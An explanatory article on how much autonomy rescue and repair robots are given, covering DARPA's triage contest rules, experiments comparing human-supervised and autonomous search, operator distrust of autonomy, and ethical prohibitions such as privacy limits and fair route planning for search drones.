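# Freedom of action and prohibited actions in rescue and repair robots

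## What do rescue and repair robots decide for themselves today?

People send rescue and repair robots into places too dangerous, cramped or remote for a human crew. Ground robots on tracks or legs enter collapsed buildings and look into the voids under the rubble. Drones search from above, and small ones fly in through windows. Most firefighting robots are heavy vehicles with a water cannon. Newer robots find injured people and estimate how badly each one is hurt, so that medics know where to go first. Among repair robots, crawlers and remote arms inspect or dismantle nuclear plants, drones and cable-riding robots check power lines, and servicing spacecraft dock with satellites to refuel or move them.

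Rescue robots had their first serious trial in the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001, where operators sent them beneath debris that neither people nor dogs could enter. According to Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (2021), the operators were short of sleep and made mistakes, and dust and bad light obscured much of the camera view. Ten years later, after the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers with only brief training drove military-grade robots through the buildings for hours at a time, wearing hazmat suits while radiation alarms went off. People steered the robots in both disasters, in conditions that made it hard to steer well. Much research since then has tried to shift some of the operators' decisions to the robots.

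### One building, searched three ways

Engineers use "level of autonomy" to mean how far a robot makes its own decisions and acts on them. The levels range from complete human control to complete machine control. The search of an office block after an earthquake illustrates the differences between them.

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot directly from a distance. The operator might sit in a truck across the street with a joystick and a screen. She turns the robot left at the stairwell, slows it for a broken floor, tilts the camera, and decides whether a grey shape under a desk is a coat or a person. If the radio link fails behind a concrete wall, the search stops unless somebody programmed a response beforehand.

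Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out tasks by itself while a person sets goals, watches and can step in. The operator now marks the ground floor on a map and presses start. Software on the robot plans the route, steers round the hole in the floor and raises an alert when the thermal camera detects something warm. The operator decides from the picture whether it is a person, and judges whether the stairs are worth the risk. She may be watching three other robots. A lost link matters less, because the robot can finish the corridor and come back into range.

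With full autonomy, the robot controls all its capabilities. After the crew releases it at the door, it chooses which rooms to search and in what order, classifies a warm shape as a living casualty, estimates the injury, sends a report and turns back when its battery runs low. But people still chose the building and wrote the software, and they usually keep a stop button, so full autonomy in the strict sense is rarer than the term suggests. A robot's level of autonomy can also change during a job. Chiou and colleagues work on what they call variable autonomy, in which control passes back and forth between operator and robot.

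### Freedom, one decision at a time

A single level of autonomy still describes most robots poorly. Discretion, the set of choices a robot may make without a person's approval, matters more in practice, and designers grant it one choice at a time. The robot in the office block might be allowed to pick its own route but not to push open a door.

An unusually explicit example comes from a contest in casualty assessment. Triage, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA defines it, is the process of quickly assessing patients to determine who needs care first. The agency's Triage Challenge ran for three years and asked teams to do this with drones and ground robots, in staged disasters with actors and manikins as the wounded. For the final, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) settled who decides what:

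| Decision | Who makes it, and within what limits |
|---|---|
| Route and camera position | Robot or human operator; some prizes and stages require the robot to navigate alone at least 60% of the time |
| Speed | At most 5 metres a second on the ground and 15 in the air |
| Where to travel | Anywhere inside a geofence, a boundary that the software holds as map coordinates |
| How near to come to a casualty | No nearer than 2 metres on the ground; 1 to 10 metres for drones, depending on weight |
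| What to touch | Nothing: no contact with casualties, no clearing of rubble |
| Who is hurt, how, and how urgently | Software alone; team members may neither confirm nor correct it |
| What to say to a casualty | Software alone |
| What to do when the link drops | The team decides beforehand; small drones indoors should land where they are |
| When to make an emergency stop | The team or DARPA |

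In DARPA's contest, a person may take over the steering, but the software must judge whether somebody is bleeding to death or already dead. Team members may not even mark a region of interest on an image, because DARPA wants to measure how well algorithms can assess injuries from a distance, and human help would distort the result. The rules were designed for that test and shouldn't be read as advice for a real earthquake.

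DARPA also needed a definition of autonomy that a referee could time. DARPA counts any human use of controllers, keyboard or mouse as teleoperation. The controllers lie on a table inside a no-go zone, and the clock runs whenever an operator enters it. The resulting percentage measures how long people kept their hands off the controls, but not how hard the robot's decisions were during that time. A robot that crosses open grass unaided for six minutes in ten therefore scores the same 60% as one that climbs a cluttered stairwell unaided for the same share of the time.

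### The position in late 2026

Recent cases consistently suggest that fire services still mostly steer their robots themselves, but there is no census to confirm this.

In May 2026 a chemical tank at an aerospace company in Garden Grove, California, overheated and began to vent toxic and flammable chemicals, and over 50,000 residents had to leave. US Navy firefighters brought a Thermite RS-1, a firefighting robot nicknamed Johnny-5. It entered the danger zone on 24 May and stayed until the 27th, according to Smith, in *Navy team supports first responders in GG incident*. A firefighter operated the robot as it helped to decontaminate the entry teams, scouted, sampled the air and did remote fire suppression. It also sent live laser-mapping data to the incident commanders, who made the decisions.

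Threehalves, a prototype from the same summer, takes the same approach on purpose. It is a four-legged machine about 2.1 metres tall, with chainsaws or drills in place of hands, for felling trees and clearing debris around wildfires. An operator drives it by joystick. Infobae's *El robot que se viralizó por su apariencia inquietante* (2026) reports that its design leaves out autonomous AI to put safety and control first. Hyundai's firefighting vehicle, developed jointly with South Korea's National Fire Agency, has slightly more autonomy. Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first* describes a driving system that scans the terrain and helps guide the vehicle round hazards, while the crew outside watches the video and forms the plan.

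Fire services have a practical reason to be content with remote control. The Los Angeles City Fire Department values its robots most for keeping crews out of conditions they might not survive, according to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026). Remotely steered robots already do this, so autonomy would have to be justified by other benefits, such as reach, speed or the number of machines one person can run.

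The robots at the Fukushima nuclear accident had various autonomous capabilities, but their operators didn't use them, which Chiou and colleagues attribute to a lack of trust. A decade after the accident, they found that robots in nuclear decommissioning, hazardous inspection and urban search were still predominantly teleoperated, with little or no autonomy to help the operator. That finding dates from 2021, so it may not describe what nuclear operators do now.

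Casualty assessment has advanced much further, at least in tests. The Triage Challenge ended on 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in College Station, Texas. The scenarios were a military compound, a residential area after a tornado, and an attack on critical infrastructure. Herschbach (2026) reports for the University of Maryland that the university's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million top prize. It finished ahead of the team from Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, which had beaten it 728 points to 630 in DARPA's 2025 round.

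RoboScout's drones and robot dogs carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. They search for victims, measure heart rate and breathing, and look for blood loss, amputations and signs of respiratory distress. An inference engine then combines these observations to infer what the sensors can't measure directly, including how soon each person needs evacuation. The results appear as coloured pins on the medics' tablets. The rules barred humans from editing any of this before it reached the medics. In the final, the systems also had to name the casualties for the first evacuation vehicles, with 4 to 12 seats to fill, which comes close to deciding who leaves first.

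Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal earlier in the year in which robots assessed victims and human medics did all the treatment. The scene was a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles with two dozen victims. Two drones and three robot dogs had ten minutes there before two medics went in. One dog asked a bloodied man to move his arms, took pictures, and told him, "I need to assess others. A medic will be here soon." On a map, red pins marked people in high need, yellow pins marked those in lower need, and black pins marked the dead. The medics looked at the map and split the patients between them ("You go to 22, I'll go to 1"). One of them called the live pictures "game-changing", but the team ran this demonstration itself, and Tucker mentions no comparison run without robots.

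It is less clear how much RoboScout's machines navigated on their own in the final, because Herschbach gives no scores and doesn't report the share of time they ran autonomously. Under the rules, only teams whose systems ran autonomously for at least 60% of each run through the first three test courses could enter the rounds with medics. If DARPA applied that rule as written, the winner met it.

### Why people still hold the controls

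Chiou and colleagues gave three reasons why robots still relied on teleoperation. Disaster sites are unstructured and keep changing. The work requires human abilities, such as judging from incomplete information whether a victim is alive, weighing the risk of an action, and talking to victims. Industries where failures have serious consequences are also conservative and do not trust autonomous systems. Five years later, some of these reasons hold up better than others.

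Robots can now cross disordered sites more easily than they once could. DARPA's triage courses included rubble, stairs, darkness and smoke, and the leading teams' robots had to get through much of this without human control. Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA's hope for the future of cave warfare* describes a legged robot on the winning team in the agency's 2021 underground contest that repeatedly walked into a hanging false wall and backed off for several minutes. But the triage courses left out extreme temperatures, uncontrolled fire and hazardous materials, which were most of what made Garden Grove dangerous. They also forbade the robots to move anything. The objection is therefore weaker for movement but almost as strong as before for handling objects, which repair largely consists of. Zachary Bortoff, a doctoral student who helped write the code for RoboScout's dogs, told Tucker,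 "You can't predict how a robot will respond to weird environments."

The claim that only humans can judge a victim's state has weakened the most, at least as a description of what robots do. Several teams now automate the whole process, from finding victims to assessing them. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents a University of Pennsylvania system that locates victims, measures vital signs, grades injuries and assesses mental status. It is less clear how well robots judge. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) analyses two runs by Carnegie Mellon's robots in the contest's first round, in 2024. The robots had to report nine findings on each of 20 casualties, 180 in all. The detectors alone reported 55 findings,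 of which 25 were correct. The team then added a Bayesian network, which infers missing findings from the others by probability, using rules from three emergency-medicine experts. With it, the system reported 171 findings, of which 96 were correct.

That raises the share of correct findings from 14% to 53%, mostly because the system answered more often. Among the answers it gave, accuracy rose only from 46% to 56%. The detectors had produced no head-injury readings for anyone, and the network supplied 19 answers, 15 of them correct. A medic who receives such a report needs to know which findings a sensor picked up and which the software filled in. The figures are two years old and the systems have improved since, but DARPA still required only 60% accuracy for a triage prize in 2026. These accuracy levels are a reason to leave final treatment decisions to a medic, but they have little bearing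 on who should steer. *ATRACT* (2026), which describes a drone system for battlefield triage, takes this approach to treatment, presenting the software's assessment as decision support with a human in the loop.

Distrust is the reason that holds up best. *The future of rescue robotics* (Nosengo, 2019) describes interviews that researchers held in 2019 with seven rescue experts from agencies in five countries. The experts wanted robots as tools to support their own work and did not consider AI reliable enough. The makers of Threehalves were still designing for such customers in 2026. A fire chief who hears that a system is right a little more than half the time has good reason to keep a person on the controls, and the distrust should ease as the technology's record improves.

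San Bernardino County's fire district in California has ordered five firefighting drones that would let a single pilot supervise several at once, with deliveries due in the first half of 2027, according to AVweb's *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*. The fire chief wants to stop 90% of fires before they grow beyond ten square feet. His department has not yet released operational results showing whether the drones can do this, and the announcement did not specify what approval the aviation regulator would require for one pilot to run several aircraft.

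## Does more freedom of action make these robots more useful?

Whether extra discretion finds more casualties, saves time or spares robots from damage depends a great deal on which decision the robot takes over.

### What discretion promises

The oldest argument for more freedom of action is that radio links fail behind concrete. Live video makes the problem worse because it needs so much bandwidth. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes an interface from the Idaho National Laboratory in which video took 3 million bits per second. With a simple 3-D map in place of the video, the whole interface needed 64,000. Crews can also move closer to the robot, but this can put them in danger. Fukushima's robot operators had to approach areas of high radiation to deploy their remote-controlled machines, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot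 Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*. A cable can replace the radio link, but cables fail too. Quince No. 1, which entered the Reactor 2 building in June 2011, went missing on its first mission when its cable snapped, as *Japan's Robots* recounts. A robot that can carry on alone, or at least find its own way back, is less exposed to these problems.

Giving robots more freedom of action can also free up the operator's attention. When firefighters in Dortmund drove robots round a mock tunnel accident in January 2011, they spent about half their time navigating and a third of the remainder looking for a way through, which is about two-thirds of the mission in total (Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*). Earlier research reviewed in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues,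 2022) found that an operator can often steer only one robot at a time through a complex task, but can supervise four to eight that run themselves most of the time.

Some events also happen too fast for an operator to react. A two-legged robot that trips has a fraction of a second to recover, and a team from MIT wrote software that automatically put a foot out when it detected a fall coming. The Idaho robots slowed in small steps as they neared an obstacle and stopped about two inches short of it, whatever the operator commanded with the joystick. Falls and collisions like these are dangers to the robot itself. None of the comparisons below involved a live fire or a building that was still collapsing, so the claim that autonomy helps against those hazards rests on analogy.

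### What speaks against it

Disaster sites differ from the places where engineers develop their software. Robin Murphy is an American roboticist whose rescue-robotics centre has worked at 30 disasters since 2001. In *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments* (2019), she points out that damage to a structure makes earlier knowledge of it likely to be wrong. Perception software is especially prone to failure in these conditions. After the Blanco River floods in Texas in 2015, 21 people were missing along five miles of river and flood plain, and volunteers with drones collected more high-resolution images than searchers could easily examine. Murphy reports that computer vision didn't solve this problem because seasons and vegetation differed.

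Operators can also lose track of what the robot is doing. The Idaho robots had a routine for freeing themselves when stuck. In early tests it started without warning, which confused some users, and video showed them trying to control the robot at the same time as the routine. The engineers changed the routine so that the robot asked permission first. Even a simple collision guard can confuse people. As a robot approaches a doorway, its camera shows the next room before its body has cleared the door frame. The guard stops the robot, and the operator can't see why because the camera shows only an empty room.

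### Who drives better?

The controlled comparisons of driving date from 2005 and 2022. Robots now see and walk better than they did in either year, so the scores are out of date, but the lessons about human attention are probably less outdated.

The Idaho researchers tested whether autonomy helps even when circumstances don't require it. They compared a "safe" mode, in which a person steered and the robot only prevented collisions, with a "shared" mode, in which the robot drove and the person could redirect it at any time. Shared mode is a form of supervised autonomy. In the first experiment, 107 visitors to a science fair, aged 3 to 78 with a mean age of 14, each had 60 seconds to find five objects, including two mannequins and a mock bomb. People in shared mode found 2.87 objects on average, compared with 2.35 in safe mode.

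A one-minute run in a small arena tests little besides quick driving, so the researchers ran a harder test at the St. Louis Science Center with 120 volunteers, most of them high-school students, in teams of six. In each team, two people drove, two read the map and two worked the camera. Their task was to get a view of three mannequins in a maze. Even though splitting up the work kept everyone's load light and the data link held, the shared-mode teams finished sooner, in 467 seconds on average against 641 for the other teams. They also made fewer navigational errors, 16.8 against 25.1.

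The time saving is convincing. The error figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers counted an error each time somebody pushed the joystick towards an obstacle that the robot had already detected, and slower teams had more time to do this. Dividing by the average running times gives nearly the same rate in both modes, about 2.3 errors a minute in safe mode and 2.2 in shared mode. All the participants were also novices, so the results are weak evidence of how a fire service's trained operators would perform.

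Robinson and her colleagues tested experts from a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team had tied for the top score in DARPA's 2021 underground contest and come second on the tie-break. Four of the 16 search missions were hour-long runs in Queensland caves, which the researchers analysed afterwards from the logs. Operators had taken over the steering for a total of under nine minutes in these four runs, which raised the question of whether the robots needed operators at all.

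The experiment consisted of the remaining 12 missions, arranged in six pairs. On a test site in Brisbane with ramps, rocks, stairs and dark passages, three or four tracked and legged robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor. In each pair, one of two operators ran a course with full freedom to intervene, then watched the robots search the same course without his help.

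| Measure | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| From the robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From review to submitted report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

Human help accounted for about one object in ten. But operators who were directing robots took longer to look at what the robots had found. In a real search, an extra minute or two of delay could matter to the person under the rubble.

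In both conditions, including "robots alone", a person checked every detection before it counted, because the detectors raised so many false alarms. In the other condition, operators used the joystick for only about two minutes in each half-hour. For 70% of the mission, the robots drove themselves while the operator assigned tasks or marked areas to search first. The experiment therefore compared supervised autonomy with something close to full autonomy, and the supervised teams did somewhat better. Supervised autonomy also did better than guarded steering in the Idaho experiments. The two sets of experiments involved different people and robots in different decades, but both results favour an intermediate level of autonomy.

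How much an operator helped depended on the terrain. In one pair of runs, the researchers had narrowed a passage with an extra obstacle. The robots got stuck there on their own, but the operator could guide them through. On the last day's course, the autonomous teams covered as much ground as the supervised ones, and in the final pair of runs the robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner without help. Some interventions had little to do with the robots. One operator said after a run that he had felt more need to step in, perhaps because the course was harder and perhaps because he was in a worse mood than the day before.

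Six pairs of runs are weak evidence. Both operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs, so the results are little evidence of how a firefighter with a week's training would do. The supervised run always came first, so each operator already knew the course when he reviewed the autonomous robots' findings, which may explain part of his extra speed. Robinson and colleagues report a 34% lower rate of safety stops with an operator, but there were only two stops with an operator and three without. The researchers had also placed radio relays around the course beforehand, so communications were fairly good throughout, and the runs barely tested the best reason for letting a robot act alone, which is poor communications.

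DARPA's 2026 triage contest is far more recent, but its rules barred hands-on teams from the rounds with medics, so it provides no such comparison.

### Handling things

Repair work requires more than driving. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, held after the Fukushima accident, is still a useful source on this, although its finals took place in 2015 and used an earlier generation of robots. Twenty-three teams sent robots, many of them humanoid, through a mock disaster. The robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a drill, cross rubble and climb stairs.

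DARPA throttled the data link during parts of the course and designed the event to favour teams with more autonomy. It also chose Boston Engineering to lead an independent study of how people and robots worked together. The researchers broke each task into small steps, watched the robots and the control rooms of teams that consented, and compared 20 teams' methods with their results. They found that a team's success didn't depend on how much autonomy it used, and that leading teams used very different amounts.

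The throttled link often hurt hands-on teams less than expected, apparently because their operators found ingenious ways to work with it. A data channel stayed open throughout, too slow for video but fast enough to report the angles of the robot's joints. Some teams used those angles to draw a "ghost" of the robot in its current pose on top of the last good picture, and carried on working. Similarly, the Idaho researchers had found in a separate experiment that 64 museum visitors explored as much of a maze with the 3-D map as with video. A better display can often make up for a poor link, but not for a complete blackout, which the Boston Engineering researchers say would require much more autonomy.

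Rehearsal and a stable body were also associated with success. To rehearse, the operator planned a movement on a simulated robot and looked at it from several angles before letting the real one move. Well-trained teams that did this were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams without that combination. Robots that stood on wheels, tracks or four limbs failed 2% of their attempts at the door, while those balancing on two legs failed 20%. Each fall brought a ten-minute penalty.

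The teams chose their own methods, and a strong team probably does many things well, so these correlations may not reflect the effect of autonomy alone. With 20 teams, a moderate benefit from autonomy could also have gone unnoticed. But the teams largely knew the tasks in advance, including the sizes of many of the objects. That suits pre-programmed movements, so the course should, if anything, have favored automation, which makes the lack of a visible advantage harder to dismiss. No robot completed the course without some input from its operator.

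### Murphy's Law of Autonomy

Robots deployed at disasters tend to act less autonomously than their designers intended. David Woods and colleagues named this "(Robin) Murphy's Law" in 2004, after the roboticist whose case studies suggested it. As Kruijff and colleagues quote it, any deployment of robots "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", and this creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problem.

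A robot designed to work mostly on its own can be hard to control when its software fails. Suppose a team designs a robot to search a building while one person watches. The team gives her a map and a list of alerts, but no assistant. At the site, the software can handle the corridors but not a collapsed stairwell, so she has to steer. She must do this on a screen designed for watching, with little practice at the hardest part of the route. She may not even know that she needs to take over. One of the expert operators in Brisbane complained that he had no good way of learning about a motor fault until he checked that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

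The "law" is an aphorism, and nobody has measured how often it holds, but it fits Murphy's field record. When she showed an audience robots at work in disasters, she pointed out that people had teleoperated every one of them, and added that operators turn the autonomy off. Emergencies make the extra work harder to absorb. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy argues that a responder's capacity always shrinks in an emergency, through lost sleep, discomfort and worry, just as the demands on it may grow. At the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in 2018, a pilot who hadn't flown that model of drone for over a month flew one at night, near power lines that were hard to see. Electromagnetic interference upset its compass, and it began to change direction at random. The pilot had to put more effort into flying it, but completed the mission.

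Kruijff's group also saw operators reduce a robot's autonomy in a trial in December 2011. Firefighters in Montelibretti, Italy, had 40 minutes to explore a smoke-filled tunnel containing wrecked vehicles, using a drone and a ground robot that could navigate by itself. The researchers expected the ground robot's autonomy to free the operators to look for victims. All the operators started with the robot largely autonomous but took back control about five metres in, where the path got harder and there was more to look at.

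Laursen (2013), in *Robot to human*, describes the same tunnel tests. Kruijff thought the drivers were micromanaging and told Laursen that they should have concentrated on the search. Kruijff's own paper is less critical of them, reporting that the robot's actions often failed or broke off without adequate explanation. It leaves open whether the trouble was slow, unreliable navigation or a lack of trust. The drivers' decision to take the controls looks reasonable, since the robot kept stopping for no visible reason.

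Operators' distrust of autonomy isn't always sound. Laursen reports that after the Fukushima meltdown, a driver refused to use a ground robot's autonomous navigation and got the robot tangled in its own network cable. It is unclear whether this was connected to the loss of Quince No. 1. The case shows that human control doesn't guarantee safety, which is easy to forget when the alternative is unfamiliar software, but not that the software would have done better. A route planner that maps walls and rubble but ignores the cable could tangle it too.

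Murphy attributes more than half of the failures in robot deployments to human error. Automation would not prevent all of these errors, because some of her examples are mistakes in setting it up. At Kilauea, a drone on an automatic picture-taking flight just hovered, and the pilot eventually found an altitude limit left over from an earlier job. After Hurricane Michael the same year, two crews were mapping neighbouring areas, and one had specified an area that overlapped the other's. Their drones ended up in the overlap at the same time and height, and only an alert crew prevented a collision. In both cases, automation had moved the opportunity for error from flying the drone to entering its settings, where a tired person is no more reliable.

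Adding a second responder, like adding autonomy, can reduce operator overload. Murphy cites experiments in which two responders sharing one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. A fire service with overloaded operators might do well to send a second person with the robot before buying more autonomous software.

### Which decisions gain

Freedom of action helps most with reflexes, such as stopping short of a wall or putting out a foot to steady itself. The robot has to do these things faster than a person can see the problem and react, and a good outcome is easy to define. The robot should also decide what to do when the link to its operator fails, because nobody else can. CSIRO's robots headed back towards base by themselves to exchange data, and returned when their batteries ran low.

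Robots are also more useful when they can choose their own routes across passable ground and divide a search area among themselves. Both expert operators in Brisbane became more willing to leave these decisions to the robots, and one described the lesson as "let the robots do their thing". The benefit should grow with the number of robots per person, although the operators doubted that the course there had room for more than about four.

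It is better for a person to decide where to look first, because they can draw on knowledge the robots lack. One operator would have sent Spot, a four-legged robot, into a tunnel full of side passages that suited its legs, but the software sent it elsewhere. Making this kind of choice takes little attention, because a person can mark a priority area on the map and leave the driving to the robot.

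A person should decide whether a robot enters treacherous ground. During one autonomous run, Spot walked into a patch of grass and fell, and the operator said he would have steered it away. The robots' maps were too coarse to show that a gap between rocks could trap a foot. Once a robot is in a tight spot, though, taking over may make matters worse. On an earlier cave run, operators who distrusted the software took control and rolled their robots over, damaging them.

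In Brisbane, letting the robots decide for themselves whether a detection was real helped little, because the detectors raised so many false alarms that people had to check them. Newer detectors may have changed this, so the test is worth repeating.

More freedom of action helped least with handling objects. In the approach that worked at the Robotics Challenge, the operator identified the valve and placed a virtual model of it in the robot's map. The software then worked out how to move the arm. When the map was out of date, a robot could complete the whole grasping motion with its hand beside the valve. In a damaged plant, the valve may be bent or missing, so somebody needs to look before the arm moves.

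## Which actions do operators condemn or dread?

A robot that may choose its own route still needs rules about what it must not do along the way. Designers usually start by asking the people who will work with the robot which actions they object to. These people consider some actions wrong whatever the outcome, and fear others because of what might follow.

Operators condemn an action when they think it is wrong in itself, even if it turns out well. For example, firefighters would object to a search drone sending pictures of an injured woman to a television station, even if she never found out and the broadcast brought in donations. Operators dread an action when they fear its possible result, which is often rare and irreversible. For example, they dread driving a heavy robot over a cracked floor with people trapped beneath it, but nobody minds if the floor holds.

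"Condemned" and "dreaded" are not standard terms in robotics, but the difference between them matters for design. A condemned action calls for a rule about the act itself. The drone's software can check where a picture is going and refuse any address outside the rescue services, without anyone estimating how much harm the picture would do. A rule is harder to write for the cracked floor, because almost any movement through a damaged building carries some chance of hurting somebody, and a robot forbidden to take any such chance would have to stay outside.

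For dreaded actions, designers therefore need to limit the chance of the bad result and decide what period the limit covers. If a robot has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone in each building it searches, the chance that it injures at least one person over 200 buildings is about 18%. A fire chief who expects to run hundreds of searches may therefore find a limit too loose even if it seems strict for a single search.

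Some actions are both condemned and dreaded. Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021), in *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, point out that the data a rescue robot gathers could be maliciously exploited or could compromise people's privacy. Exposing a victim's picture is wrong in itself, and there is also reason to fear what a criminal might do with it. A rule about where the robot may send pictures addresses the exposure but doesn't stop a thief from breaking into the server, so the designer also has to make a break-in less likely.

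### What firefighters told researchers

In *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues (2017) describe workshops they held with rescue workers as part of TRADR, a European research project. They wanted to find out which values mattered to the people who would use rescue robots, and where those values conflicted. The findings below are based on a summary by Battistuzzi and colleagues, who count three workshops and 23 firefighters.

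One conflict is between the crew's safety and the victims' care. A robot can take a firefighter's place in the most dangerous work, but it may be worse at handling objects, understanding the situation and making contact with victims. Medical staff who reach a casualty only through a robot may find it harder to carry out triage or give advice. Robots can also malfunction, and even one that works as intended may fail to recognise a person and run into them. Harbers and colleagues add that a wounded person trapped alone under a collapsed building could find the sudden arrival of a robot shocking.

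The concern about triage dates from when people expected the robot to relay a medic's questions and instructions. In DARPA's recent contest, robots assessed casualties themselves and talked to them without a human script. That removes the awkward remote conversation, but it makes it more important to ask what the medic loses by not being there.

Collecting information can also conflict with privacy. Robots record victims' bodies, wrecked homes, and the physical and mental stress of rescue workers. Harbers and colleagues concluded that the benefits of collecting this information largely outweigh the harm, provided that only professional rescue organisations see it and that they use it only for rescue. Both conditions are rules about actions, and they are hard to follow in the confusion of a disaster, when many people want the pictures quickly.

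A ban on sharing data can also be too strict. Battistuzzi and colleagues also reviewed a paper by Tanzi and colleagues that describes the 2005 terrorist attack on London. Emergency services misread what the Data Protection Act required, and their failure to share data contributed to inefficiencies and mistakes. A robot that withheld a casualty's picture from the ambulance crew on privacy grounds would repeat that error.

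Harbers and colleagues also worried that people who overestimate a robot may send it on jobs it can't do or give families false hope, and that people who underestimate it may leave it unused. It is also hard to decide who is responsible for damage a robot causes when it acts unsupervised, which is largely a legal question.

Twenty-three firefighters from one research project can't represent the whole profession, and it is unclear how many of them shared each concern. The workshops produced values and tensions, which a designer still has to turn into prohibitions. For example, a designer could replace "respect privacy", which is too vague for a robot to follow, with "send no images outside the rescue network", which software can check.

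### How much anyone has written about this

Battistuzzi and colleagues tried to find everything published on the ethics of rescue robots. They searched five databases for "ethics" together with "rescue robot" or "disaster robot" and got 429 results. They narrowed these to 42 by screening titles and abstracts, and only six papers discussed the ethical issues in more than a passing remark. Two of the six, by Harbers and colleagues and by Carlsen and colleagues, drew on workshops with potential users. Carlsen and colleagues didn't report how many people took part.

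The reviewers found seven themes. Fairness and discrimination came up in four of the papers, and privacy, responsibility and safety each came up in three. Two papers discussed replacing human workers, one discussed false or excessive expectations, and one discussed trust.

The search terms partly explain why there are only six papers. Wang, Christen and Hunt (2021), in *Ethical Considerations Associated with "Humanitarian Drones"*, looked at drones in aid work, accepted reports from aid organisations as well as academic papers, and kept 47 of 1,188 articles. Their 11 areas of concern overlap with the seven themes on harm, justice and respect for individuals. They also include respect for communities and procedural justice, which concerns how people reach a decision rather than who gains from it. A village that wasn't consulted might object to a drone flight even if the drone harmed no one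 and mapped the flood accurately. The flight would then be condemned by the villagers, not the operators.

Most of the seven themes don't describe a robot's actions. Fire services decide whether to replace firefighters with robots, and manufacturers decide whether to exaggerate what their robots can do. Safety, privacy and fairness are the easiest themes to turn into prohibitions on the robot itself.

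It matters whose interests a prohibition would serve. Carlsen and colleagues suggest that rescuers may dislike robots that record video because the recordings let other people watch and judge their work in a way that wasn't possible before. A designer who banned recording on that objection alone would protect the crew from scrutiny that victims' families might reasonably want.

The reviewers found fairness to be the most common theme overall, but did not find it in the paper by Harbers and colleagues. Perhaps nobody asked the firefighters about it. Unfairness in a search may also be hard to see from the ground, because it can arise without any person or robot doing anything objectionable.

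### A wrong with no forbidden act

In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) simulated a drone searching Oxford for victims after a disaster such as an earthquake. The drone started from a base in the city centre, had to return there to recharge, and used census data to head for densely populated areas. The centre is full of students. When the drone thoroughly searched the streets around its base, more than half the people it found were aged 20 to 24, an age group that makes up about 15% of the city.

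An accepted principle of disaster ethics is that rescuers should attend first to the people most at risk. Students in their early twenties could probably survive longer without help than the older residents, who live further out and further apart. The drone therefore finds many people but neglects those likely to need it most. The simulation covers a single trip, so it doesn't show whom the drone would reach last, but every trip planned the same way would favour the same streets.

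The researchers measure this route's unfairness over the whole path, dividing the number of people from one group by everyone along the route. No single move is therefore wrong in itself, and whether the drone should fly down a street depends on where it has already been. For example, a street might have 30 residents, all in their early twenties. If the drone has already found 170 older people, adding this street brings the young to 30 out of 200, or 15%, which matches their share of the city. If most of those 170 people were students instead, the same street would make a lopsided search slightly worse.

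That causes trouble for ordinary route planners, which score each step and add up the scores. As a shortcut, Brandão and colleagues scored each square of the map by how far its residents differed from the city average, and had the planner keep the total low. Measured over the whole path, its routes were about twice as unfair as those from a planner that judged complete routes. The researchers also warn that the shortcut, though meant to prevent discrimination, could steer a drone away from minority neighbourhoods because they differ from the average.

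The planner that judged complete routes did much better. It produced a range of routes on which 17% to 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. Even the least fair of these routes found slightly more people than the thorough search of the centre and matched the city's age mix better. Within the range, however, a closer match meant finding fewer people. Brandão and colleagues would show these routes to the emergency responders and let them choose.

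The case shows that such patterns can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Census data record where people live, but after an earthquake a rescue team would also want to know which buildings had fallen. Age is only a rough guide to risk. The first route is objectionable on the principle that the most vulnerable should come first, but matching the city's age mix does not meet that principle either. If a drone put the most vulnerable first, old people would make up a larger share of those it found than of the population.

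A fairness rule can also have unwanted effects. When the researchers required the drone to find equal numbers of men and women, it found fewer of both than when it had to match the city's proportions. Balancing the route by ethnicity left it skewed by age and gender. Any such rule also needs data on who lives where, which raises the privacy problem again, because an observer might infer something about the residents from the drone's path.

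A list of forbidden acts can't capture a wrong that builds up over many acts. Somebody has to check the whole route before the drone takes off, and the running total over several trips. The same applies when software ranks casualties for evacuation, as it did in the final of DARPA's contest, because each ranking may look defensible even when the pattern over a hundred of them does not.

### The fear of losing control

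Operators also fear losing the power to step in. *Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, reports interviews from November 2023 with five people from five space-robotics companies. One interviewee said of colleagues who were used to having humans involved, "they're gonna wanna feel like they can take that control back". The interviewee thought this added nothing to safety. To build trust, the company still let people abort its robot's operations, though it knew that an abort at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at greater risk.

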